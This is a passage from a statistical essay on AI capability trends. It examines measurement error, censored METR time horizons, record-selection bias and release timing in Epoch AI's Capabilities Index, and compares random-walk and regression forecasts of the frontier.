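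In the paper, these two have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on its scale equals about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51, converts to 146.7 points, close to the 147.1 in Epoch AI's data of September 2026. The paper's rate of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 ECI points a year.

The paper's error bars show how far one capability can move before the fit gets 5% worse. They indicate how precisely the data determine the value, but they don't measure sampling error. For the September data, Epoch AI used a bootstrap, drawing from the existing results at random with replacement and refitting the scale 500 times. The 90% intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the refitted scores and mostly reflect which benchmark results happened to be available. Resampling the same benchmarks can't reveal whether developers have tuned their AI models to them, and Epoch AI lists such tuning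 as a weakness of the index.

The published score is also based on an AI model's best results. As *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out, Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark among the settings tested, such as different amounts of thinking. The highest of several noisy results tends to be too high, so an AI model tested in many settings has a small advantage over one tested in a single setting.

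A single capability score also hides differences in what AI models are good at. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than its capability score predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. So when the record passes from one company's model to another's, part of the difference in their scores can come from the mix of benchmarks.

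### What the new Bayesian version changes

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, November 2026) describes a Bayesian replacement for the least-squares fit. The S-shaped curve and the two anchors stay the same, but each benchmark now has its own noise level. The noise is largest for expected scores around 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

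The new fit uses a beta distribution, which covers only values strictly between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI changes a perfect score to 0.999 before fitting. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) drew attention to this step. Suppose that a benchmark's noise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, which is about what Epoch AI assumes before seeing the data. Changing perfect scores to 0.9999 instead of 0.999 would then increase the support for an expected score of 99%, relative to 90%, by a factor of about 145, even though the AI model's answers are the same. This choice mainly affects estimates for the strongest AI models, because they get perfect scores most often.

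### Old AI models get new scores

Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, new results can change an AI model's score even if nobody has tested that model again. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. By September 2026 its score was 153.06, with an interval from 151.28 to 155.05.

A revision of 0.93 points is small compared with either interval, but it has a large effect on short-term rates. Gemini 3 Pro came out 103 days after GPT-5, whose score is always 150. Gemini 3 Pro's earlier score gives a rate of 14.1 points a year between the two models, and its later score gives 10.9.

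All the scores in a frontier series should therefore come from the same edition of the index, especially after the change of method. A week after Álvarez and Barry's report, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Adding that score to the September series, which ends at 162.5, would probably mix two methods, and part of the 11.5-point difference could then come from the change. A fair test of how well a forecast would have worked must instead use the scores as they stood when the forecaster would have seen them.

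### Why errors are shared and grow toward the top

An error in one benchmark's estimated difficulty affects the ECI scores of every AI model tested on it, whereas a measurement error in one fossil sample doesn't affect the next. The *Rosetta Stone* paper suggests that its fit may somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models do well on them yet. Success on those benchmarks would then raise scores too much, so recent record releases would all score a little too high until stronger AI models arrived and their scores fell. The revision to Gemini 3 Pro's score fits this pattern, but one case is weak evidence.

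The anchors are another source of shared error. Epoch AI gives them no uncertainty, and every other AI model's interval describes its position relative to them. But GPT-5's benchmark results are as noisy as any other AI model's. If the fit underestimates its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5%, the whole scale stretches, because GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition. An AI model that belongs at 153 moves to 154.2, and one that belongs at 162.5 moves to 164.2. A trend of 14 points a year becomes 14.7. The time scale of a fossil series can be stretched in a similar way, but here the stretch affects the trait, which is the capability score.

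Errors also grow because strong AI models score near the top of most benchmarks, where the curve is too flat to measure capability precisely. The curve's steepness at an expected score *p* is λ*p*(1 − *p*), and the error in capability is the noise in the score divided by this steepness. Scores near the top are less noisy, but the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks. With ARC-AGI's slope λ and the noise level assumed above, one benchmark gives a standard error of 1.9 ECI points at a score of 50% and 6.8 points at 98%.

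Both effects appear in the September data:

| AI model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

GPT-5.1 has a narrow interval partly because it is close to an anchor. If we treat the intervals as roughly normal, the standard error is 0.9 points for o1 and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5, so o1's score should get about five times as much weight. But some intervals are clearly lopsided, which a normal distribution can't reproduce. The one for o3-pro extends 1.5 points below its score and 3.8 points above it.

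### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon is measured in a more natural unit, human working time. To estimate it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to an AI model's successes and failures against the logarithm of the time that people needed for each task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may not be equal increases in difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how human time relates to difficulty for AI, they found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI models improving at a constant pace would have seemed to speed up as they crossed the 2-to-30-minute range.

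The human times also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty when estimating the time horizons, which made their intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every time horizon by the same factor only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the slope doesn't change. An error in the ECI's anchors, however, does change the slope. One untested possibility is that more skilled people did the harder tasks, in which case the error would depend on task length and could distort the doubling time too.

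The larger problem at the frontier is a shortage of long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the 5-hour figure were exact, that interval would be consistent with anything from almost no progress to a time horizon that doubles every three weeks. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests include few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of those are guesses, and that the newest AI models solve nearly all the tasks.

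METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval covers 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. Statisticians call a measurement like "at least 16 hours" censored, which means that the true value lies beyond a known limit.

For a censored reading, the likelihood should use the probability of any reading above the limit, not the density at the measured value. Suppose that a model of progress predicts the logarithm of the next reading with a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly what METR's interval implies:

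| Predicted time horizon | Probability of a reading above 16 hours | Density at exactly 16 hours, relative to a prediction of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 17% | 0.64 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 1 |
| 40 hours | 97% | 0.19 |
| 80 hours | 99.9% | 0.006 |

The reading is evidence against slow progress if it is treated as censored, but it then hardly distinguishes between 40 and 80 hours. Treating it as exact makes it strong evidence against fast progress, and a series of such readings would make the frontier seem to level off at the test's ceiling. METR's upper limit of 55 hours suggests that the results also contain some information about how high the true value could be. Fitting the individual successes and failures directly would be the best solution, because it would use that information without needing a cut-off.

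METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), was published on 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but AI models do worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Time horizons from the old and new sets of tasks shouldn't be combined into one series unless enough AI models have attempted both sets.

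The ECI and the time horizon are not independent checks on each other. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, the ECI's underlying scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a shared measurement artefact might explain why both showed an acceleration in 2024. Developers and benchmark makers respond to each other, so a change in what they focus on could affect both measures.

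### Which date belongs to an AI model?

The dates are also uncertain. Researchers could date an AI model by the end of its training, its first use inside the company, its release or its evaluation. The end of training is closest to when the capability first existed, but companies rarely publish that date. First internal use matters most for studying how AI speeds up AI research. The release date marks when the public can use the model, but it also depends on safety testing and commercial timing. The evaluation date is the least suitable for measuring pace, because a model may be tested long after it was built.

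Even release dates can be ambiguous. Epoch AI lists "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" under 25 January 2024, at least eight weeks after the month in its name.

If every company released its AI models exactly three months after first using them, the choice between those two dates would shift the whole series without changing any rate. Unequal delays do change rates. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are 3.06 points apart in the September data. With invented delays, the effect would be:

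| Delay before GPT-5's release | Delay before Gemini 3 Pro's release | Time between first internal uses | Rate, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 103 days | 10.9 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 133 days | 8.4 |
| 30 days | 60 days | 73 days | 15.3 |

Over a longer series, such differences matter less unless the delays gradually grow or shrink. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the frontier gained 25.8 points in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year. If the delay had shrunk by 30 days over that period, the rate would be 14.2 points a year when calculated from dates of first internal use.

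Independent dating errors add noise, as they do for fossils. At a trend rate of 14 points a year, a 30-day error shifts a score by 1.15 points relative to the trend, about as much as the standard error of many ECI scores. To allow for this, an analyst can add *m*² times the variance of the dating error to the error variance, where *m* is the trend rate. A delay that changes over time needs separate treatment, because its effect is indistinguishable from a change in the trend rate.

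### A measurement rule for AI scores

For uncensored scores, the measurement rule of a state-space model can be written as

z_i = y(t_i) + e_i, with Cov[e_i, e_j] = R_ij

where *z*_i is the reading for AI model *i*, *y*(*t*_i) is the true capability of the frontier at its date, and *e*_i is the error. For fossils, the covariances in *R* are zero, but for the ECI they are not. Published intervals provide only the variances. Estimating the covariances requires the individual bootstrap refits, or the equivalent draws from the new Bayesian fit, to see which scores rise and fall together. With them, an analyst can treat GPT-5's 150 as exact, because the other scores then carry its error. Without them, that one reading would get too much weight.

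The joint method can add the full error covariance matrix to the covariance matrix that the model of change implies. A standard Kalman filter assumes that the errors of successive readings are independent, so any shared error has to become part of the hidden state. A censored reading contributes the probability of exceeding its limit to the likelihood. The standard filter can't handle this exactly, so the analyst needs simulation or numerical integration.

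Ignoring the covariances can hide real change. Suppose that two neighbouring record releases each have a standard error of 1.5 points and that their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference has an error variance of 1.8. An analyst who assumed independent errors would expect 4.5. If the frontier also had a step variance of 10 per year, random change over an average gap of 53 days would add about 1.5, for a total variance of about 3.3. Subtracting the assumed 4.5 gives a negative number, so the estimated step variance would tend toward zero and the trend rate would seem more certain than it is, as in Ergon's simulations.

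## Does the AI frontier behave like an evolving lineage?

A fossil sample gives the average of one population, which descends from the population in the previous sample. A point on the AI frontier is the best of several competing products, and a different developer may have set the previous record.

The 13 record releases in Epoch AI's September data come from three companies: ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. In 5 of the 12 steps, the record passed from one company to another. The two smallest steps within OpenAI, from o3 to o3-pro (0.45 points) and from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro (0.29), came from "Pro" versions of models that OpenAI already sold, not from a new generation.

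Sales data suggest that a company's next AI model builds on its last one, which is something like inheritance. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. It estimates that a leading model loses about 96% of its revenue share in a year, although the model itself doesn't change. The capability that its developer carries into later models loses only about 40 to 50% of its value. These figures measure economic value, not test scores.

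### What could the optimum stand for?

In Lande's model, selection pushes back a population that overshoots its fitness peak. Market demand is one possible source of selection on AI models, and as Zhang and colleagues estimate it, it has no such peak. At a given price, greater capability always brings a larger market share, and an AI model that is one standard deviation more capable has about 15 times the share. Market share rises much more steeply with capability in programming than in trivia, but it rises in both.

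A peak appears only if we subtract the cost of building and running a more capable model. The optimum is then the most profitable level of capability, and the lag shows how far companies are from it. This would be hard to check because it requires detailed cost data, and, as Zhang and colleagues note, no developer discloses how much of its development spending goes into individual versions.

The optimum could instead be the best that current computing power and methods allow. The lag would then be the time needed to turn what is possible into a released product, and part of it is observable. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, the company began using an early version of that model internally on 24 February 2026 and published its system card, a report on capabilities and safety, on 7 April. The gap is 42 days, or 1.6 points at 14 points a year. If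 this were the whole lag, the pull strength would be 8.7 per year and the half-life 29 days. The full lag must be longer because training also takes time.

Companies have started to publish more of the data needed for such a check. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's trends in ECI and pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. The charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above the best released one, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

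Pretraining loss alone would be an incomplete optimum because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that openly downloadable reasoning models still improve when perplexity (another way of expressing the loss) is held fixed, about half as fast as the best open models do.

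The equations also fit a limit on what is possible imperfectly, because they let the trait fluctuate to either side of its optimum, while nothing can exceed a true limit. With an average gap of 1.6 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, the frontier would be above its limit 14% of the time. The model is a better approximation when the average gap is large compared with the fluctuations.

For companies that follow the leaders, the optimum could be the frontier itself, which would make the lag easy to measure. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and puts the gap at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. A settled lag should equal the trend rate times the delay, but at 14 points a year, a four-month delay gives only 4.7 points. Faster progress at the frontier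 doesn't explain the difference, since the record rose at about 15 points a year from December 2025 to June 2026. One possible reason is that both series move in steps, so the delay depends on how one measures it.

The delay may not be constant either. Chinese models have trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, but Epoch AI found that the delay varied between 4 and 14 months. With a single pull strength, that range would have to come from random change and measurement error.

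### How much does picking the best score exaggerate?

Suppose a paleontologist recorded the largest skeleton in each sample instead of the average. Increasing the sample from 25 to 50 skeletons would raise the expected maximum by 0.28 standard deviations, even if the species hadn't changed. The AI frontier has the same problem because it tracks the highest score, which probably reflects luck as well as ability.

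If several models are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is too high by

bias = c_n × s

on average. Here *s* is the standard error and *c*_n is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. With a standard error of 1.3 points, about that of GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of five models looks 1.5 points too good. That equals 39 days of progress at 14 points a year.

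A constant bias shifts the whole series up without changing the trend rate. But if the number of contenders doubles to ten within a year, the bias grows by 0.5 points to 2.0, and that increase looks like progress.

The bias is smaller if the errors are partly shared, because a shared error doesn't affect who comes first. It is also smaller if the contenders really differ:

| Assumption (standard error 1.3 points) | Bias with 5 contenders | Bias with 10 contenders |
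|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Equally good, errors with a correlation of 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| True capabilities vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, independent errors | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the last case, doubling the number of contenders also raises the top scorer's true capability by about 1 point. This gain is real, but it comes from more attempts rather than better methods.

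On 1 September 2024, seven models in Epoch AI's data were within 3 points of the record, including the record holder. A year later there were three, and in mid-August 2026 there were four. Selecting the highest score therefore probably exaggerated the record more in 2024 than in 2025, which would make progress between those dates look slightly slower than it was.

### Why records hide noise

The rule for including a model also depends on its error. If the standing record is a fixed number and a new model's score has a standard error of 1.3 points, the chances are:

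| True capability relative to the standing record | Chance of setting a new record | Average error if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point below | 22% | +1.7 |
| Equal | 50% | +1.0 |
| 1 point above | 78% | +0.5 |
| 2.2 points above | 95% | +0.1 |

A typical step of 2.2 points is therefore fairly reliable, while small steps are often partly luck. Small steps can also disappear when Epoch AI recalculates the index. In the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-4's lead, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, so Claude Fable 5 did not set a record. In the September data, it did, by 0.8 points.

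The fossil models assume that steps are normally distributed, which can't be true of a record series because it can only rise. The 12 steps have a mean of 2.2 points and a standard deviation of 1.5. A normal distribution with those values would produce about one fall in 12 steps. The misfit is mild, but without falls the series lacks the evidence needed to identify noise with these models.

If true capability rises steadily at 14 points a year, a model released 16 days after another is better by 0.6 points. With independent errors of 1.3 points in each score, the newer model would still score lower 37% of the time. A fossil series would include such falls as evidence of noise, but a record series omits them. The remaining steps average 1.7 points instead of 0.6, and their variance is 1.5 instead of 3.4. Subtracting the known error variance of 3.4 then gives a negative step variance, as in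 many of Ergon's simulations.

The effect on the trend rate is much smaller over a long series. An inflated record raises the score that the next one must beat, so the errors don't add up from step to step. They mainly distort the step variances and the pull strength, because the analyst has to estimate these from the scatter.

### GPT-4's 352 days at the top

GPT-4 held the record from 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders since then, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led longest, for 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two interpretations, that GPT-4 was far ahead of its time and that competition has become much fiercer since.

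Both would explain a frontier that stands still while other companies catch up. A moving-optimum model doesn't fit this pattern well. If GPT-4 was above its optimum, the model predicts that capability will fall back, but GPT-4 didn't get worse. The companies trailing it kept improving, but their progress didn't show up in the record-setting results for almost a year.

Measurement error could account for part of the pause. Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year, so the frontier should have gained 5.8 points in the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but it gained only 0.3. The errors in the two scores give their difference a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the shortfall of 5.5 points is only 1.6 standard deviations, even before allowing for random change.

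The length of the run also depends on a small difference in scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.2 points below GPT-4. Had it scored slightly above, the run would have ended after 317 days using Epoch AI's release date for GPT-4 Turbo, or after about eight months using the month in the model's name.

A period without new records also differs from a gap in the rock, because missing sediment gives almost no information about the trait. While GPT-4 held the record, companies and research groups released more than 50 other models that are in the September data, and only GPT-4 Turbo came within 4 points of the record. A Kalman filter given only record-setting releases would treat the whole period as missing data and leave out this evidence.

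The same mistake can occur at the end of a series. The September data continue for 65 days after Claude Fable 5, to 13 August 2026, without a new record. Including those days lowers the frontier's overall rate from 14.9 to 13.5 points a year.

### When release dates depend on scores

Gaps in a fossil series depend mostly on how sediment built up and survived, rather than on the trait being measured. The gaps and the trait aren't completely independent, since a change in sea level could both interrupt the sediment and move the optimum of a marine species. But AI companies know their models' test results when they choose release dates, and they can wait until a model beats its rivals, so the gaps between benchmark results can depend directly on the scores.

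Zhang and colleagues derive a simple rule for when to release. If a release has a fixed cost and small improvements attract few customers, a company should release only once its unreleased gain reaches a threshold. Each release would then improve on the last by the same amount, and the time between releases would indicate the speed of progress.

This turns out to be less harmful than it sounds. Suppose capability inside a company follows a random walk with trend rate *m* and step variance σ², and the company releases whenever it has gained Δ points. Without measurement error, the rate calculated from a single step then averages

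m + σ²/Δ

because quick gains produce short gaps and therefore very high rates. With *m* = 14, σ² = 10 and Δ = 2, the average is 19 points a year, 5 too many. Dividing the total gain by the total time avoids this problem in a long series, and the usual estimate of the step variance also remains correct on average.

The serious problem arises when companies apply a release threshold to noisy scores. A company that releases a model once it beats a rival's on benchmarks tends to release when the errors are in its favour. Those errors can enter the ECI because Epoch AI's data include scores that developers report themselves.

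The record releases give only weak evidence about which rule companies follow. The gaps between them average 53 days with a standard deviation of 26, whereas gaps between completely random releases would have a standard deviation about as large as their mean. This regularity is consistent with a threshold, but also with an ordinary product schedule. The correlation between gap length and step size is 0.28, but it is −0.25 without the first step, so 12 steps are too few to identify the rule.

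Zhang and colleagues found that highly capable models arrived on OpenRouter at a rate of 0.54 a week, but in only 24% of weeks. Independent arrivals at that rate would fall in about 42% of weeks, so releases come in clusters. We would expect this if companies respond to each other, but also if one company releases several versions at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna.

Medical statisticians have studied this problem because patients see a doctor more often when they are ill. *Mixed effects models for healthcare longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* (2018) uses one equation for the time between visits and another for the patient's health, linked by a parameter γ. If γ is zero, the timing carries no information about health. *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* (2024) adds a third equation for whether the doctor takes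 a particular measurement at a visit. In AI, the visit corresponds to a model's release, the taking of a measurement to having enough benchmark results for an ECI score, and the patient's health to the capability that the score measures.

However, the medical methods can't be applied directly to AI. They estimate how timing and health are related by comparing many patients, but there is only one frontier. Treating each developer as a patient would give perhaps half a dozen useful series. Past releases also influence later ones. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) warns that including a patient's observation history creates a circular dependence, because the same hidden characteristic affects both past and current observations. Forecasting is even less developed. According to *Backward Joint Model for the Joint Dynamic Prediction* (2023), no known method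 used informative observation times to improve predictions for individual patients.

### Which series would fit the model better?

To estimate the pull strength and the step variances, we need a series that can fall. One option is to follow a single product tier, such as Anthropic's Opus models, whatever they score. The September data allow a comparison:

| Series | Readings | Span in days | Falls | Points per year, first to last |
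|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record releases, o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 635 | 0 (by definition) | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 7 | 428 | 0 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, without Pro, Codex and smaller versions | 6 | 336 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) to 3.7 Flash | 8 | 483 | 2 | 12.3 |

The tier series contain three drops in score that a series of record scores would leave out. The tiers' rates are broadly similar to the frontier's. Measurement error alone gives each of the three tier rates a standard error of almost 2 points a year, so the differences between them mean little.

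A tier is closer to a lineage than the frontier is, because one company develops it and each AI model replaces the last. But six to eight readings are very few for a statistical model with five or more parameters, and companies can change what a tier means. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna span almost 5 points, and treating Sol as the successor to GPT-5.5 is a judgement. Some selection also remains, since a company is unlikely to sell a new Opus that does worse than the old one in its own tests.

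A developer's complete line of models, including unreleased ones, would be better still. If the developer tested every model as soon as training finished, the dates would no longer depend on release decisions. Anthropic has the data for such a series, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes an internal version of the ECI from the public one, so scores from the two shouldn't be mixed. The series would also describe only one company's progress, which can slow down while the frontier speeds up.

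The other option is to use all AI models and treat the frontier as a hidden upper limit:

z_i = F(t_i) − d_i + e_i, with d_i ≥ 0

Here *z*_i is the score of model *i*, *F*(*t*_i) is the frontier at its release date, *d*_i is how far the model falls short of that frontier, and *e*_i is the measurement error. *F* could follow a moving-optimum process. An unusually high score would then raise the estimated frontier by less than the full amount, because some of the score could be luck. Models that fell just short of the frontier, including the releases that failed to beat GPT-4, would also help estimate it.

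This approach fits the way AI models compete better than a single lineage does, and it would use well over 100 scores instead of 13. Its weakness is the assumption that the distribution of the shortfalls *d* stays constant. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano on the same day as GPT-5, but nano scored 9 points lower because it is a much smaller model. If companies release more such models, the typical shortfall grows, and the estimated pace of progress at the frontier could be too low. Restricting the data to each developer's largest models would help, but the analyst would have to choose them by something other than their scores.

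## Can the models separate trend from noise in the current frontier?

The statistical models can only partly separate trend from noise. The 13 record releases among reasoning models show a clear upward trend of about 13 to 15 ECI points a year. The uncertainty in that rate depends on whether deviations from the trend last, and the score errors are large enough to hide lasting deviations. The series contains almost no information about how strong any pull toward an optimum is.

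The estimates below come from applying the standard formulas to Epoch AI's September data:

| AI model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval | Days since last record | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97 to 138.02 | – | – | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92 to 143.72 | 96 | 6.03 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62 to 147.29 | 104 | 1.96 | 6.9 |
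| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34 to 148.51 | 16 | 2.43 | 55.5 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 145.97 to 151.30 | 55 | 0.45 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | none (anchor) | 58 | 2.49 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.88 to 152.47 | 61 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.28 to 155.05 | 42 | 2.77 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04 to 157.24 | 23 | 2.01 | 31.9 |
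| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 153.70 to 159.65 | 56 | 1.15 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10 to 161.24 | 28 | 2.33 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95 to 164.88 | 49 | 3.16 | 23.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 | 47 | 0.77 | 6.0 |

The highest rate comes from the shortest gap, and it is sensitive to the exact date used. The data behind Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-4's lead also include an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025. Counting from that date lengthens the gap before o3 from 16 to 22 days and lowers the rate from 55 to 40 points a year.

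### A straight line or a random walk?

An ordinary regression line through the 13 scores rises by 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6 and a 95% interval of 12.8 to 15.6. The scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

For a random walk with a trend, the estimated rate is the average gain between the first and last scores, 14.9 points a year. The step variance is estimated from the differences between the actual gains and the gains this rate predicts. For example, the rate predicts a gain of 3.9 points for the first step, and the actual gain was 6.0. Dividing each squared difference by the length of its gap in years, adding up the results and dividing by 11 (12 steps minus one estimated rate) gives a step variance of 21 squared points per year. The standard error of the trend rate, σ/√*T*, is then 3.5, and the 95% interval runs from 7.2 to 22.5.

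The two rates nearly agree, but the second has a standard error more than five times as large as the first. Regression treats deviations as temporary, so the 13 scores are separate measurements of the same line, and their errors average out. In a random walk, a deviation such as o1's 1.6 points above the line carries over into every later score, so several large steps in a row look the same as a faster trend.

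Fitting a regression to all the scores doesn't avoid this problem. If the frontier follows a random walk with a step variance of 21, the slope's true standard error is 3.7, about six times what the regression formula gives.

The random-walk estimate depends more on the ends of the series than the slope of the line does. Leaving out o1-mini lowers the estimate from 14.9 to 13.4 points a year, but lowers the slope only from 14.2 to 13.9.

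Ecologists face the same choice when they estimate whether an animal population is growing. Humbert, Mills and colleagues point out in *A better way to estimate population trends* that regression ignores random changes in the population itself, while a common alternative based on a random walk ignores errors in the counts. State-space models allow for both. *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends* used such a model and found trends similar to those from linear models. The AI estimates also agree on the rate, so the choice of model mainly affects the uncertainty.

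### What have forecasters of other technologies found?

The closest precedent is *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which analysed the falling costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. Earlier work had usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with a trend, which forecast more accurately on average, especially over short periods.

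Their test imitated real forecasting. For each technology, they went back to a past year, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. In the notation used here, the model predicts an average squared error of

σ² (τ + τ²/*T*)

for a forecast τ years ahead from a series of *T* years, apart from a correction for having to estimate σ². The first term comes from future random changes and the second from uncertainty about the trend rate. The squared errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large at every distance. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that an unusually large change in one year tends to be followed by another, with a correlation of about 0.45.

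Applied to the AI frontier, the formula gives these forecasts for 31 December 2026:

| Method | Forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the published scores | 169.9 | 167.3 to 172.5 |
| Epoch AI's line, refitted to 500 resampled versions of the index | 169.9 | 166.2 to 176.3 |
| Random walk with a trend | 170.8 | 163.7 to 177.9 |

Epoch AI's interval is almost twice as wide as the plain regression's because it includes uncertainty about the scores. It is still narrower than the random-walk interval, which allows for lasting deviations. The record of 174 that Epoch AI announced in November 2026 lies above the plain regression's interval and inside the other two, but it isn't a fair test because it comes from the new version of the index.

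The difference in uncertainty between the straight line and the random walk grows as they forecast further ahead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolated its trend three years ahead and projected a gain of about 1.65 units, or 40 ECI points. For a forecast three years beyond the 13 releases, the standard deviation is 2.6 points with the straight line and 13 points with the random walk.

### Can the score errors explain all the scatter?

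The random-walk estimate treats every score as exact, so it counts errors in the scores as real changes in capability. The published intervals imply standard errors of 0.9 to 2.0 points, but GPT-5 has no published interval.

If the errors are independent, the error variance of each step is the sum of the variances of its two scores. Errors alone should then produce a mean squared deviation from the expected gain of about 3.7. The observed value is 2.4. Subtracting 3.7 from 2.4 gives a negative number, so the estimated step variance is zero.

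A value as low as 2.4 isn't surprising, because with only 12 steps the mean squared difference would vary between such series with a standard deviation of about 2. But a value this low means the reported errors are enough to explain the scatter without any random change in the frontier.

A second check gives the same answer. We fit a line that gives more weight to the more precise scores, then divide each score's squared deviation from the line by its error variance. If errors in the scores explain all the scatter around the line, these values should sum to about 11, which is 13 scores minus two fitted parameters. The sum is 10.5 if we treat GPT-5's score as exact, and 10.3 if we give it a typical standard error of 1.3 points.

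The order of the steps also suggests that the scatter is temporary. Independent errors of equal size should give neighbouring steps a correlation of −0.5, because each error affects two steps in opposite directions. In a random walk, the correlation should be close to zero. After subtracting the expected gain from each step, the correlation in the frontier series is −0.57. With 12 steps, the standard error is roughly 0.3, so the evidence is only suggestive.

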